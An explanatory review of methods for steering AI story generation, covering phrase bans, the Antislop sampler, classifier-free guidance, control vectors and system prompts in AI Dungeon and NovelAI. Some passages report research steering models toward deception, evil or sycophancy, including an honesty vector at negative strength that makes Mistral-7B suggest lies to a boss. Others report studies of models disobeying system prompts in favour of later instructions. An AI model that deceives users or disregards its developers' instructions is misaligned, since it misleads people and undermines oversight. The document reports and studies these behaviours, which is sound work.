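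The third step is again a phrase bias, since multiplying a probability by 10^(−10s) is the same as adding about −23s to the logit. But the tool applies it only where the banned phrase began. For example, if the model wrote "catatonic", the word "cat" becomes less likely at that spot but not in the rest of the story.

Paech and colleagues give an example of a soft ban, where s is less than 1. The user has banned "tapestry" with s = 0.2 but asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, and the filter removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so the model writes "Tapestry". Without the filter, the model would have chosen a different token about half the time, since the others had a combined probability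 of 0.01, and most of them would have made little sense.

This method does not solve the problem of "pale" and "old". When the model writes "a pale ghost", the tool goes back to "ghost" and leaves "pale" in place. The model then has to find something else that is pale, and half the passages still do this. A method that sometimes goes back further, as AprAD does, could replace "pale" too.

### What the Antislop tests found

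To decide what to ban, Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from prompts posted on Reddit. They then divided the frequency of each word or phrase in the model's output by its frequency in human writing. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers did. That ratio is so high partly because the name is very rare in human writing. The overlap between models is more informative. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5 percent of the 67 models they examined, and more than two-thirds of the models' lists of overused phrases included a voice that was barely a whisper.

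They tested the remedies mainly on Gemma-3-12B, with lists of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns and 1,000 outputs for each condition. GPT-5 graded the writing for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100. The sampler removed every banned pattern and scored slightly higher. Ordinary token bans, which used a logit bias of −100, lowered the score to 28 with the longest list, and the output was full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent sentences.

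This is strong evidence against using token bans for a long list of phrases, and it agrees with Sukino's warning. It is weaker evidence against banning ten words, because banning 8,000 patterns blocks thousands of first tokens at once. The grades also came from a language model using a rubric that emphasizes the kinds of damage that token bans cause. Paech and colleagues ask for human raters to repeat the test.

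A soft ban can, to some extent, suppress unwanted uses of a phrase while allowing wanted ones. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 percent of the banned phrases from ordinary stories, but fully allowed one when the prompt asked for a story that used it three times. The sampler can also ban patterns that no list of tokens could describe. Using a set of regular expressions (rules for matching text), it eliminated sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small model that overused them.

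Backtracking slows generation. The sampler produced 69 percent less text per second with a list of 1,000 patterns. With 8,000, it produced 96 percent less, making it about 25 times slower. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, measured on a server handling many requests at once, with a version of the tool that checked for banned text only after each chunk of output. With a hobbyist's list of 48 phrases, the sampler would backtrack much less often.

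### Training the ban into the model

To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues used the sampler to produce training data. Each time it backtracks, it records the text before the banned phrase, the token that would have started the phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. In one example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Isolde".

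Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), raises the logits of the alternatives only until they exceed the rejected token's logit by a set margin. A penalty keeps all other tokens' logits close to their original values. Using the same data, the researchers compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model to prefer one response over another.

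| Gemma-3-12B | Banned patterns removed (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO also did well with Mistral-Small on a smaller list, removing 89 percent of it, but it removed only 66 percent with Llama-3.3-70B. Llama tended to become repetitive, so the researchers trained only its last layer. The method also depends heavily on its safeguards. When the researchers effectively disabled the rule that stops the pushing, Gemma's quality score fell to about 20 and the model began repeating single words.

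A ban trained into the model does not slow generation, but the user cannot switch it off for one story. Training it also requires access to the model's weights, which NovelAI's subscribers and AI Dungeon's players do not have.

### Telling the model not to mention something

The easiest way to ban a topic is to write a sentence such as "Do not mention ghosts." This is likely to backfire with a base model, because it puts ghosts into the context of a story that had none. Instruction-tuned models can have the same problem. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) named it after the difficulty people have in not thinking of a pink elephant.

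They generated conversations that led naturally toward a subject, then had several models write the next reply. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to avoid that subject and talk about a named alternative instead. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden subject, and it agreed with one human annotator 98.5 percent of the time and with another 94.5 percent of the time.

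| Model | Mentions without the instruction (%) | Mentions with the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34 | 34 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |
| OpenHermes-7B after extra training | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34 | 15 |

The instruction did not help the two OpenHermes models, even though it offered them something else to talk about. Sometimes they answered the question and then apologised for discussing a forbidden topic. GPT-4 did much better but still broke the rule in about one reply in eight. Some of the conversations included direct questions about the forbidden topic, which makes the test harder than ordinary writing.

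The extra training used pairs of replies, one that mentioned the subject and a revision that did not. The test used different subjects from the training, so the models had learned to avoid whatever subject the prompt named. That ability evidently depends on training. All these models are old now, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would mention a subject it was told to avoid.

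### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance offers a way to use the pink elephant effect instead of fighting it. The technique came from image generators, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. The tool runs the model twice for every token, once with the story as context (s) and once with a different, "negative" context (n). It then exaggerates the difference:

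log P̂(w) = log P(w | n) + γ [log P(w | s) − log P(w | n)]

The tool then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. When γ is 1, the negative context has no effect. A larger γ favours words that the story makes more likely than the negative context does.

For example, suppose "fog" has a probability of 10 percent in Mara's story and 2 percent in the negative context, while "and" has 10 percent in both. At a γ of 1, the two words are equally likely. "Fog" becomes about 2.2 times as likely as "and" at a γ of 1.5, and 25 times as likely at a γ of 3. Rearranging the formula shows that this too adds a bias to each token's logit, equal to (γ − 1) · log[P(w | s) / P(w | n)]. The user doesn't have to list the words, because the model's probabilities show which ones are typical of the story.

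With a γ of 3, people preferred the guided output of GPT4All, a chat assistant, in 75 percent of comparisons. Guidance also concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and Sanchez and colleagues found that high values of γ made the output worse. Guidance requires an extra run of the model, which roughly doubles the computation for each token.

*CFG*, a SillyTavern guide by kingbri with contributions from Sanchez, lists three tools that supported the technique: NovelAI, TabbyAPI and text-generation-webui. The guide's example is John, a character who should be cheerful but keeps turning gloomy. The user enters `[John's feelings: sad, depressed]` as the negative prompt and sets γ to 1.5, then adjusts it by trial and error. Setting γ below 1 makes John sadder. Processing two prompts takes more graphics memory, and users who run out may have to shorten the context.

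NovelAI recommended leaving the negative prompt blank. Guidance then compares against what the model would write on an empty page, so it strengthens whatever sets this story apart from the model's default prose. Users could also enter something to avoid, such as "Suddenly, I felt a sharp pain in my side," which the model received without the story. In kingbri's account, by contrast, the two prompts differ only in the lines about John's feelings, so the difference between them should be mostly about his mood.

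Two unrelated contexts differ in many ways, and guidance exaggerates all of them, which may explain why NovelAI found the results noisy. NovelAI warned that the noise increased with γ and that a good value of γ could stop working when the user changed the context size, the output length or another sampling setting.

Guidance can only amplify an effect that the prompt already has. Castricato and colleagues used it with a γ of 1.5 to make the OpenHermes models more sensitive to the system prompt, but it had minimal effect either before or after the extra training. This is unsurprising for the original models, because the instruction alone had hardly changed how often they mentioned the forbidden subject. It is harder to explain for the retrained models, in which the instruction had cut mentions by half or more.

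A negative prompt about ghosts should work better for a base model than an instruction not to mention them. Text about ghosts makes "ghost" more likely in the negative context, and guidance then makes it less likely in the story. The same should happen to "phantom" and "spectre", which a ban on the word "ghost" would miss. None of these sources includes a measurement of this, but a user could compare the ban with the negative prompt by generating a few hundred passages with each and counting how many include a ghost, whatever word is used for it.

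## Activation addition and control vectors

Activation addition works earlier in the model's calculation than a word ban or a phrase bias. The tool adds a vector to the numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next, and the remaining layers use the changed numbers to compute scores for the whole vocabulary. A ban on "ghost" removes only that word, and a phrase bias affects only the words a user has listed. Researchers usually call the added vector a steering vector, while hobbyists, who took up the method in 2024, call it a control vector.

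### From pairs of passages to a vector

Llama 3.1 8B, the model in several of the studies below, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Making and using a vector for a style takes four steps:

1. Write pairs of passages that describe the same thing in two styles.
2. Run the model on each passage and record its activations at one layer.
3. In each pair, subtract one style's activations from the other's, then average the differences.
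4. Multiply the average by a strength and add it at the same layer for every token the model writes.

In symbols:

v = (1/n) Σ_i [h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)]

h_t ← h_t + α v

Here x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ are the two passages in pair i, h(x) is the model's activations for passage x at the chosen layer, h_t is its activations while it writes token t, and α is the strength.

Suppose a writer wants Mara's story to sound tense, and the model has only three numbers per token. One pair of passages describes Mara opening a door, and the other describes Tom lighting a lamp:

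| Scene | Tense version | Plain version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | (5, 6, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 4, 1) |
| Lamp | (1, 7, 8) | (3, 3, 3) | (−2, 4, 5) |
| Average | | | (0, 4, 3) |

The first number rose in one scene and fell in the other, so its changes cancel out, presumably because it had more to do with doors and lamps than with tension. The other two numbers rose both times. At a strength of 0.5, the tool adds (0, 2, 1.5), which would change a token's activations from (4, 1, 2) to (4, 3, 3.5). The later layers then compute the next word from activations more like those of the tense passages. A strength of −0.5 should make the story calmer.

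Turner and colleagues introduced the name "activation addition" in 2023 with experiments on GPT-2-XL, the model Walton had fine-tuned for AI Dungeon 2. Later that year, Rimsky and colleagues applied the averaged version, contrastive activation addition, to Llama 2, and it became a standard baseline. A trained prefix has a similar effect, but these vectors require no training. Researchers only need to run the model a few times and subtract its activations.

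### Fifty behaviours on one small model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or something neutral. They combined these prompts with 20 questions, then averaged the differences in activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. For the prompting comparison, they told the model "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

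| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the remaining category, style and format, varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than the prompt at writing in capital letters.

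Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but not supply knowledge. If they are right, a Marie Curie vector might make the model sound like a scientist without making it mention radium. A possible reason is that the averaging keeps what the Curie prompts have in common across all 20 questions and dilutes a fact that matters to only one of them.

The scores are not a direct test of this, because the judge gave each answer a single mark for how well it displayed the target behaviour. A low mark for Marie Curie could mean wrong facts, the wrong manner or a garbled answer. Garbling is possible because the quality of the public-figure answers fell early as the steering strength increased. Pirates are also an awkward case for the theory, since Bas and Novak count a pirate's vocabulary as knowledge, but many writers would call it style.

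Steering also made the answers less coherent and less relevant. Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 for prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These are averages "across all trials", and the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 20. The target behaviour was usually strongest at low to moderate strengths, while coherence approached zero at high ones. If the averages include the high strengths, they overstate the damage a user would see at a sensible setting.

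Bas and Novak acknowledge other limits to the study. They used only one layer of one small model, although format might be easier to change in earlier layers and personality in later ones. The judge may also have scored caricatures higher, because exaggerated traits are easier to detect.

Uniform steering also made the output of a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, less coherent as the strength increased in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B broke down sooner and more steeply when the vector pushed it toward an extreme persona than toward neutral answers. It should therefore be safer for a writer to tone down a melodramatic model than to make a restrained one melodramatic.

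### Answers that move the wrong way

Steering vectors can work well on average and still fail in many cases. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. In one of their examples, the question is whether the sky is often blue, and a vector for honesty should raise the logit of "Yes" relative to that of "No".

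They made each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. They tried seven ways of setting out the training prompts, and all seven had the intended effect on average. But for about a third of the questions, the vector moved the logits the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 percent for one behaviour to 50 percent for another. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because "Yes" may still score higher than "No". Multiple-choice answers are also very different from fiction, where one wrong word seldom decides the outcome.

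Vectors worked better when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. In the example with Mara and Tom, the second and third numbers rose in both scenes. If a third scene had lowered them, the average would have matched none of the three scenes well.

Bas and Novak also looked for a predictor of the steering score, and found that the size of the gap between the two sets of activations was useless, with a correlation of −0.045. The two findings are compatible because the size of the average gap does not determine how much the individual examples agree with one another.

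### How far steering falls behind prompting

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods on 500 concepts. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request. The benchmark combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so one low rating reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1 instead of 1.5.

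On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075 and the average-difference vector scored 0.322. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they scored 0.731 and 0.178. Users can also steer with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that splits activations into thousands of features, each meant to represent one concept. This method scored even lower, with 0.191 on the 9B model and 0.151 on the 2B model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this result and argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

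AxBench may also miss some of the damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's checks for side effects cover only instruction following and fluency. *Steering at the Source* found that a standard instruction-following test did not detect the early stages of a breakdown in coherence. A vector could therefore score well on AxBench and still spoil a long story.

### Copying what a prompt does

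Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined why prompting does better than activation steering. They had a model answer questions under a prompt that asked for flattery. Then they ran the same answers through the model without that prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference shows what the prompt contributed at each token.

The prompt's contribution was large at some tokens and close to nothing at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector's would be about equally large everywhere. It was consistently larger at sentence markers and at places where the answer could have become either more or less flattering.

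They built a steering method that imitates this pattern:

h_i′ = h_i + α · max(0, w · h_i + b) · z

The vector z is the direction, and the middle term sets its strength at each token. The method computes that term from the token's activations, using trained parameters w and b, and sets negative results to zero. In Mara's story, such a method might add a lot of tension after "Behind the door", where the scene could go several ways, and none in the middle of a name. The researchers trained the method to reproduce the activations of a prompted model, using only answers in which the prompt had worked.

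The table compares vectors applied at one layer with vectors applied at all layers. The trait scores are averages for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with the strength set so that the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. All the vectors except the average difference were trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Trait score, Llama 3.1 8B | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B |
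|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 30.2 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained, fixed strength, one layer | 50.1 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained, strength set per token, one layer | 74.7 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained, fixed strength, all layers | 91.3 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained, strength set per token, all layers | 96.4 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 95.7 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The best version slightly beat prompting in all three columns, but its answers on Gemma-2-2B were noticeably less relevant. Setting the strength per token raised the trait score considerably when the method acted at one layer. With all layers available, a fixed strength did nearly as well, so training the vectors and using more layers accounted for much of the improvement. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly redistribute a uniform push to the places where a prompt would have acted.

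The first row is also relevant to Bas and Novak's finding that simple steering matched prompting on misalignment behaviours, because they did not hold coherence equal. When Heyman and Vandeputte held it equal, an average-difference vector scored 30.2 on three such behaviours and prompting scored 95.7. The two teams used different prompts and judging procedures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, simple steering seems to have matched prompting partly by producing less coherent text.

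Prompting still worked better than steering on some precise instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 percent of them with a prompt and 71.9 percent with the best steering method, though steering did better on Mistral-7B. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction included a detail such as the number of sections to write. A single vector for "divide the answer into sections" cannot specify how many. Combining the two methods usually worked best. On Mistral-7B, for example, adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised accuracy from 61.8 to 85.5 percent, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

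### Control vectors on home computers

In early 2024, Theia Vogel released repeng, a programming library that gave hobbyists an easy way to make control vectors. Vogel's introduction to it, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* (vgel.me), credits a 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety and others. That paper focused on safety. Vogel wanted to know what else the method could do and tried vectors for laziness, creativity and being high on psychedelic drugs.

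To make an honesty vector, repeng has the model continue short statements of fact while pretending to be either honest or untruthful. It records the differences in activations at each layer and uses principal component analysis to find the main direction in which they vary. The process took about a minute.

Vogel then asked Mistral-7B what to tell the boss after a late party had made the user late for work:

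| Strength of the honesty vector | What the model suggested |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | Apologise and mention a "social gathering" |
| −1.5 | Say that the party was a work event |
| −2 | Say that the sky was green |
| 3 | Repeated sentences about a global pandemic |

An ordinary prompt to be untruthful produced much the same kind of lie as a control vector at a strength of −1.5. But Vogel pointed out that a user who wants a slightly subtler lie has no obvious way to reword the prompt, whereas someone using the vector can easily move its strength closer to zero.

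Vogel's creativity vector had a modest effect on fiction. When asked for a story about an idol, the model normally wrote about a pop star. With the vector, it wrote about a hall of people in white robes chanting to "the great and powerful X". Vogel called this a step up, but it is a single example.

Some of the vectors also changed things Vogel had not intended. One for self-awareness made the model talk about human emotions. The honesty vector changed how the model judged other people. Adding it made the model judge that somebody asking how to avoid prison had honest intentions, and subtracting it made the model judge the opposite. The training prompts had only told the model to act honest or untruthful. The vector may represent the subject of honesty more broadly, which would be a problem for a writer who wants one honest character in a story full of liars.

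### The creative-writing vectors

Users who run models with llama.cpp, a program for home computers, can load control vectors from a file, and since June 2024 they have been able to load several at once. jukofyork, a hobbyist, published a set for creative writing, along with the code to make more. It has eight axes:

- **Writing style:** simple or ornate language, explicit or descriptive storytelling, and narration or dialogue.
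- **Character:** empathy or sociopathy, honesty or Machiavellianism, humility or narcissism, and compassion or sadism.
- **Outlook:** optimism or nihilism.

The code builds each axis from three versions of a prompt. For one axis, these are a neutral version, "You are a novelist", and two that add an optimistic or a nihilistic description to it. The code combines these with a sample of 11,835 story ideas and subtracts the neutral version's activations from those of the other two. It then looks for directions in which the optimistic and nihilistic versions move opposite ways.

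The two ends of an axis are rarely equally far from the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose that behaviour is at 0. A prompt for optimism moves it only to 1, because the model is already so cheerful, while a prompt for nihilism moves it to −5. The midpoint is −2, and jukofyork stores the shift from 0 to −2 as a separate "de-bias" vector. On its own, this vector only removes the model's tendency toward optimism. Adding the nihilism vector moves the story another 3 units down, to −5, and adding the optimism vector instead moves it 3 units up, to 1. jukofyork insists that users always load the de-bias vector too, because without it the nihilism vector would reach only −3.

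Loading several vectors at full strength can damage the output, so jukofyork recommends reducing their weights. For n vectors with equal weights, the maximum weight for each is between 1/n and √(1/n). For example, if four vectors of length 1 point the same way, their sum has length 4, so each needs a weight of 0.25 to bring the sum back to length 1. If they are at right angles to each other, their sum has length 2, so each can have a weight of 0.5. These weights keep the combined vector the same length as a single one, but they do not guarantee that the model stays coherent, since a single vector can already be too strong.

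Hobbyists disagreed about how many examples a vector needs. In *Control vector discussion*, a 2024 thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jukofyork reported using 30,000 samples, while another user had made vectors from about five carefully edited ones. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that an average-difference vector needs a number in between. Their vectors changed a lot from one random selection of 5 to 30 examples to the next, but hardly changed when each selection had 200 to 500. But jukofyork's method has to estimate how thousands of numbers vary together, which takes more data than estimating an average. Careful editing may reduce the number of examples needed by removing accidental differences within each pair.

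### Clichés removed, and a model that fell apart

The same thread describes how one user applied these vectors to remove clichés from stories written with Command R+, a model popular with writers. The user had one vector for ordinary scenes and another for sexual scenes. The first left the model coherent. The second made it "disintegrate" because, in the user's words, it "didn't know what to say" without the stock phrases. The user thought monotonous training data had given the model only one way to write sexual scenes.

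jukofyork suspected the vector itself and explained the problem with a clock. One hand represents the activations for the wanted style, measured from the model's ordinary behaviour, and the other represents the unwanted style. At six o'clock the hands point in opposite directions, so moving from one toward the other replaces the bad style with the good one. At twelve o'clock both hands point the same way, but one is longer. The line between their tips then measures only how much of that shared quality the text has, and the shared quality may be that the text is a story. jukofyork had made vectors like this, and one of them stopped a model from writing stories at all.

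Either explanation could account for the breakdown, and the thread includes no test that distinguishes them. The user could have made a six-o'clock vector from the same examples. If the model still broke down, the training data would be the more likely cause.

The vectors removed some clichés but not others. jukofyork was pleased that characters no longer "steeled themselves for the challenges to come", a phrase that used to appear just as a grim character decided to reform. But characters still felt shivers down their spines in at least half of jukofyork's stories with one version of Gemma 2. This makes sense if the vectors mainly changed the story's outlook, since a shiver fits a bleak story better than a phrase about redemption does. A list of banned phrases would have been a better way to remove the shivers.

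The sample stories in the thread also differ in narrative person, which nobody there mentions. jukofyork posted openings from two sizes of Gemma 2, with and without a vector for darkness. Both openings without the vector are in the third person, and both with it are in the first person. That could be chance, since there is only one sample in each condition, or the vector may have picked up a convention of dark fiction. A user who compared only the mood would have missed this difference.

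### Stories modelled on Tarkovsky and Lynch

In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement* (2026), Vechtomova, French and colleagues tried to generate prose that was strange but still readable, as raw material for artists. They made 60 pairs of passages with Claude's help. In each pair, one passage described a scene plainly and the other did so in the manner of Andrei Tarkovsky's or David Lynch's films, where impossible things happen in ordinary surroundings and nobody explains them.

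They added the resulting vector at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and reduced its strength as the story went on, because a constant strength had made the text degenerate into repetition. The strength fell to half its initial value after 100 tokens and to zero after 200, although the stories could run to 400. When it reached zero, the context held 200 tokens of strange prose for the model to continue.

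Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the stories from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o ranked them in a similar order.

| Vectors and strengths | Strangeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, 2 to 6 | 1.2–1.6 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Layer 13, 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Layer 13, 8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Layer 13 at 6 and layer 14 at 3 to 4.5 | 2.0–3.3 | Mostly above 2.7 |

At moderate strengths, the vector produced conventional literary prose. In one story, a coat hung in a closet "like a ghost of another era". Between strengths 7.5 and 8, the text suddenly became much stranger and less coherent. No strength produced text that was both highly strange and highly coherent. Mistral 7B showed the same two regimes, but the change came at lower strengths.

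To fix this, the researchers split the job between two vectors. For the second, they wrote pairs of literary passages in which only one passage contained an impossible event, such as a duplicate suitcase appearing. Alone, this vector did almost nothing at low strengths and caused endless repetition at high ones. Combined with the first vector at strength 6, it produced calm contradictions like "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now."

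Six people read stories without knowing how the researchers had made them. In 16 of 24 direct comparisons, they found the story steered with two vectors stranger than the prompted one. They pointed to impossible events and objects as strange in the steered stories, and to lowercase letters and broken sentences in the prompted ones. But the prompts had asked for fragmented, experimental prose. The study did not test a prompt that asked for grammatical sentences about impossible events, which might have come closer to the steered stories.

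None of the seven scores measured whether a story followed its prompt, which is where Bas and Novak found some of the worst damage. In one case, the model was asked to write about someone finding a childhood home exactly as they left it, but it described a woman staring at a cliff and stopped after three sentences. The researchers who used the seven scores present this passage as a success. It is strange, but an AI Dungeon player who had just walked through the front door would probably consider it a failure because it ignores the house.

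### Two methods and one pattern

Makers of NovelAI's modules found that they captured style but lost facts. Control-vector users had a similar experience. One wrote in the Hugging Face thread that the style used to need correcting every time, but "now I only have to correct the story". Vechtomova and colleagues noticed that the steered stories conveyed a sense that something was wrong, as their training pairs did, but did not include the pairs' doubles or returning dead. The low scores Bas and Novak reported for public figures also seem to fit this pattern.

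Both methods show the same pattern, so it cannot be just a quirk of NovelAI's trainer, which vectors do not use, or of the 2021 models, which are much older than Llama 3.1. But both methods also reduce many examples to a small, fixed set of numbers and favour whatever the examples share. They would probably lose a rare fact like Tom's debt even if models stored style and facts in the same way. The agreement is therefore good evidence about compressing many examples into one control, but much weaker evidence about how models represent knowledge.

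Module users checked particular facts only informally, and Bas and Novak's large, systematic test did not score facts separately, so neither alone shows that style survives but facts do not.

The results also don't divide neatly between style and facts. Steering handled capital letters badly, though they are purely a matter of style, and both vectors and modules can carry subject matter. OccultSage expected a module trained on one trilogy to keep bringing up its heroine. When Vogel applied a vector for loyalty to a car dealership and asked the model to name the seventh planet, it described the seventh car in its inventory. A vector or module can evidently fill a story with smugglers, but a writer who needs Tom to owe money to Captain Voss still has to put that in the text.

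## System prompts and instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model lets a writer ask directly for things that the earlier tools could only make more likely. Given the line "Make the scene tense", it will probably write a tense scene rather than one in which a film director says the line. The writer can enter such a request once as a system prompt, and the tool sends it ahead of the story every time the model runs.

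### How a system prompt works

The model still receives one long string of tokens. Before each run, a set of formatting rules called a chat template joins the parts of the conversation and puts a role marker in front of each. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. For Mara's story, the string might start with the system marker and "You are a novelist who writes tense scenes." Next would come the user marker and "Continue the story", then the assistant marker, where the model starts writing.

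The markers work only because the model learns in training to give the system prompt priority. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that developers do not program this priority, and that some put more work into training it than others. The template for DeepSeek's R1 model places the system text at the start of the conversation without a marker, and R1 did poorly on many of the researchers' tests. After the researchers trained a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters on data that included 1,850 realistic system prompts, it beat R1 on every test.

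An author's note for a base model has no role marker. The model treats it as part of the document, so it has to resemble text that might appear in or around a story. An instruction like "Write two paragraphs and never speak for Mara" would be very odd in a novel but is ordinary in a system prompt.

Instruction-tuned models also accept a prefill, which is text that the tool puts at the beginning of the model's reply. The model continues from there, so a prefill works much like the opening sentence a writer would give a base model. If the reply starts with "The handle turned, very slowly," the model is very likely to write about what is behind the door.

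### What the tools changed and what they kept

Latitude sent AI Dungeon's newer models hidden instructions to write in the style of a text adventure. It later let players replace these with their own, according to AI Dungeon's *All About AI Instructions*. The feature did not work with two older models, Griffin and Dragon. The same page advises players to ask for what they want instead of naming what to avoid.

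AI Dungeon now assembles the context in this order:

| Order | Part | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Instructions, sent as a system prompt | Latitude's hidden instructions |
| 2 | Plot Essentials | Memory |
| 3 | Story cards | World Info |
| 4 | Story Summary | – |
| 5 | Memories retrieved by meaning | – |
| 6 | Story history | Story history |
| 7 | Author's note, in square brackets | Author's note |
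| 8 | The player's last action | The player's last action |
| 9 | Text added by scripts | – |

Latitude kept most of the old layout. Memory has a new name but remains near the top, and the author's note still comes just before the latest action. The company's *New Player Guide* compares AI Instructions to programming an author's brain, and the author's note to giving that author feedback on story type and writing style.

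When space runs short, AI Dungeon trims the system prompt before the author's note. In a 2,000-token context, the required parts can take up 70 percent, or 1,400 tokens. If the last action and the author's note take 100 tokens each and Plot Essentials takes 500, 700 are left for AI Instructions. A player who wrote 900 tokens of instructions would lose the last 200, and the story summary would be dropped entirely.

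AI Dungeon compares AI Instructions to talking to a customer support representative and the author's note to asking, "Can I speak to the manager?" By this analogy, players should put most requests in the instructions and use the author's note when those fail.

On its 2023 models, Clio and Kayra, NovelAI automatically switched on the Instruct module whenever an instruction in curly braces appeared in roughly the last 1,000 characters of the context. In September 2025 it added GLM-4.5, a general instruction-tuned model from another company, and replaced it with GLM-4.6 a week later. NovelAI lets users edit both the system prompt and the prefill, but its documentation says that the system prompt is available only on GLM-4.6, which excludes Xialong, a story-tuned version of GLM-4.6 released on 31 March 2026. Xialong takes instructions in other ways. In its text adventure mode, NovelAI sends everything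 the player types as an instruction, and for adventures outside that mode it recommends the curly brace over the old ">".

A user-written guide, *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, describes how NovelAI fits a story into a chat template. The story so far goes under the assistant marker, as if the model had written all of it. Memory goes into the first user message, above an instruction that by default is just "Write." The author's note becomes a system message, but NovelAI still inserts it near its old position, at least four lines or 800 characters from the end. If the latest stretch of story is longer than 8,000 characters, NovelAI also inserts, 2,000 characters before the end, a user message that reads "Continue."

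Both tools kept the author's note after adding a slot designed for instructions. Whether it was worth keeping depends on how well models follow instructions in that slot.

### When two instructions conflict

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, the ability to do what a given instruction asks, from instruction hierarchy, the ability to recognize which instruction prevails when instructions from sources of different priority conflict. Such a conflict would arise if a system prompt forbade the model to speak for Mara and the player then typed, "Write the whole argument between Mara and Tom."

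*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models, including GPT-4o, handle conflicts between the system prompt and the user's instructions. In one example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. When the models received only one of the two constraints, they followed it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the models' average rates of obeying the system prompt ranged from 10 to 46 percent. With short prompts, adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised GPT-4o's rate from 47 to 64 percent.

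Those models are now old, and a system prompt differs from a user message in both role and position. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated the effects of role and position using nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 newer open models. The tasks included choosing a file location and an output format. The first column of figures below gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed an instruction in the system message over a later one. The second gives the share in which it followed the later of two instructions when neither was in the system message. The ranges cover the different models in each family, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

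| Model family | System message wins, sent first (%) | Later instruction wins, no system message (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17 | 69–89 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42 | 60–81 |
| gpt-oss | 63–76 | 51–58 |

The Qwen models mostly followed whichever instruction came later. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank sources of instructions, and the models followed the system slot, which OpenAI calls the developer message, most of the time. These results exclude replies that followed neither instruction. With those replies included, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the developer message only 35 percent of the time and the larger one 51 percent.

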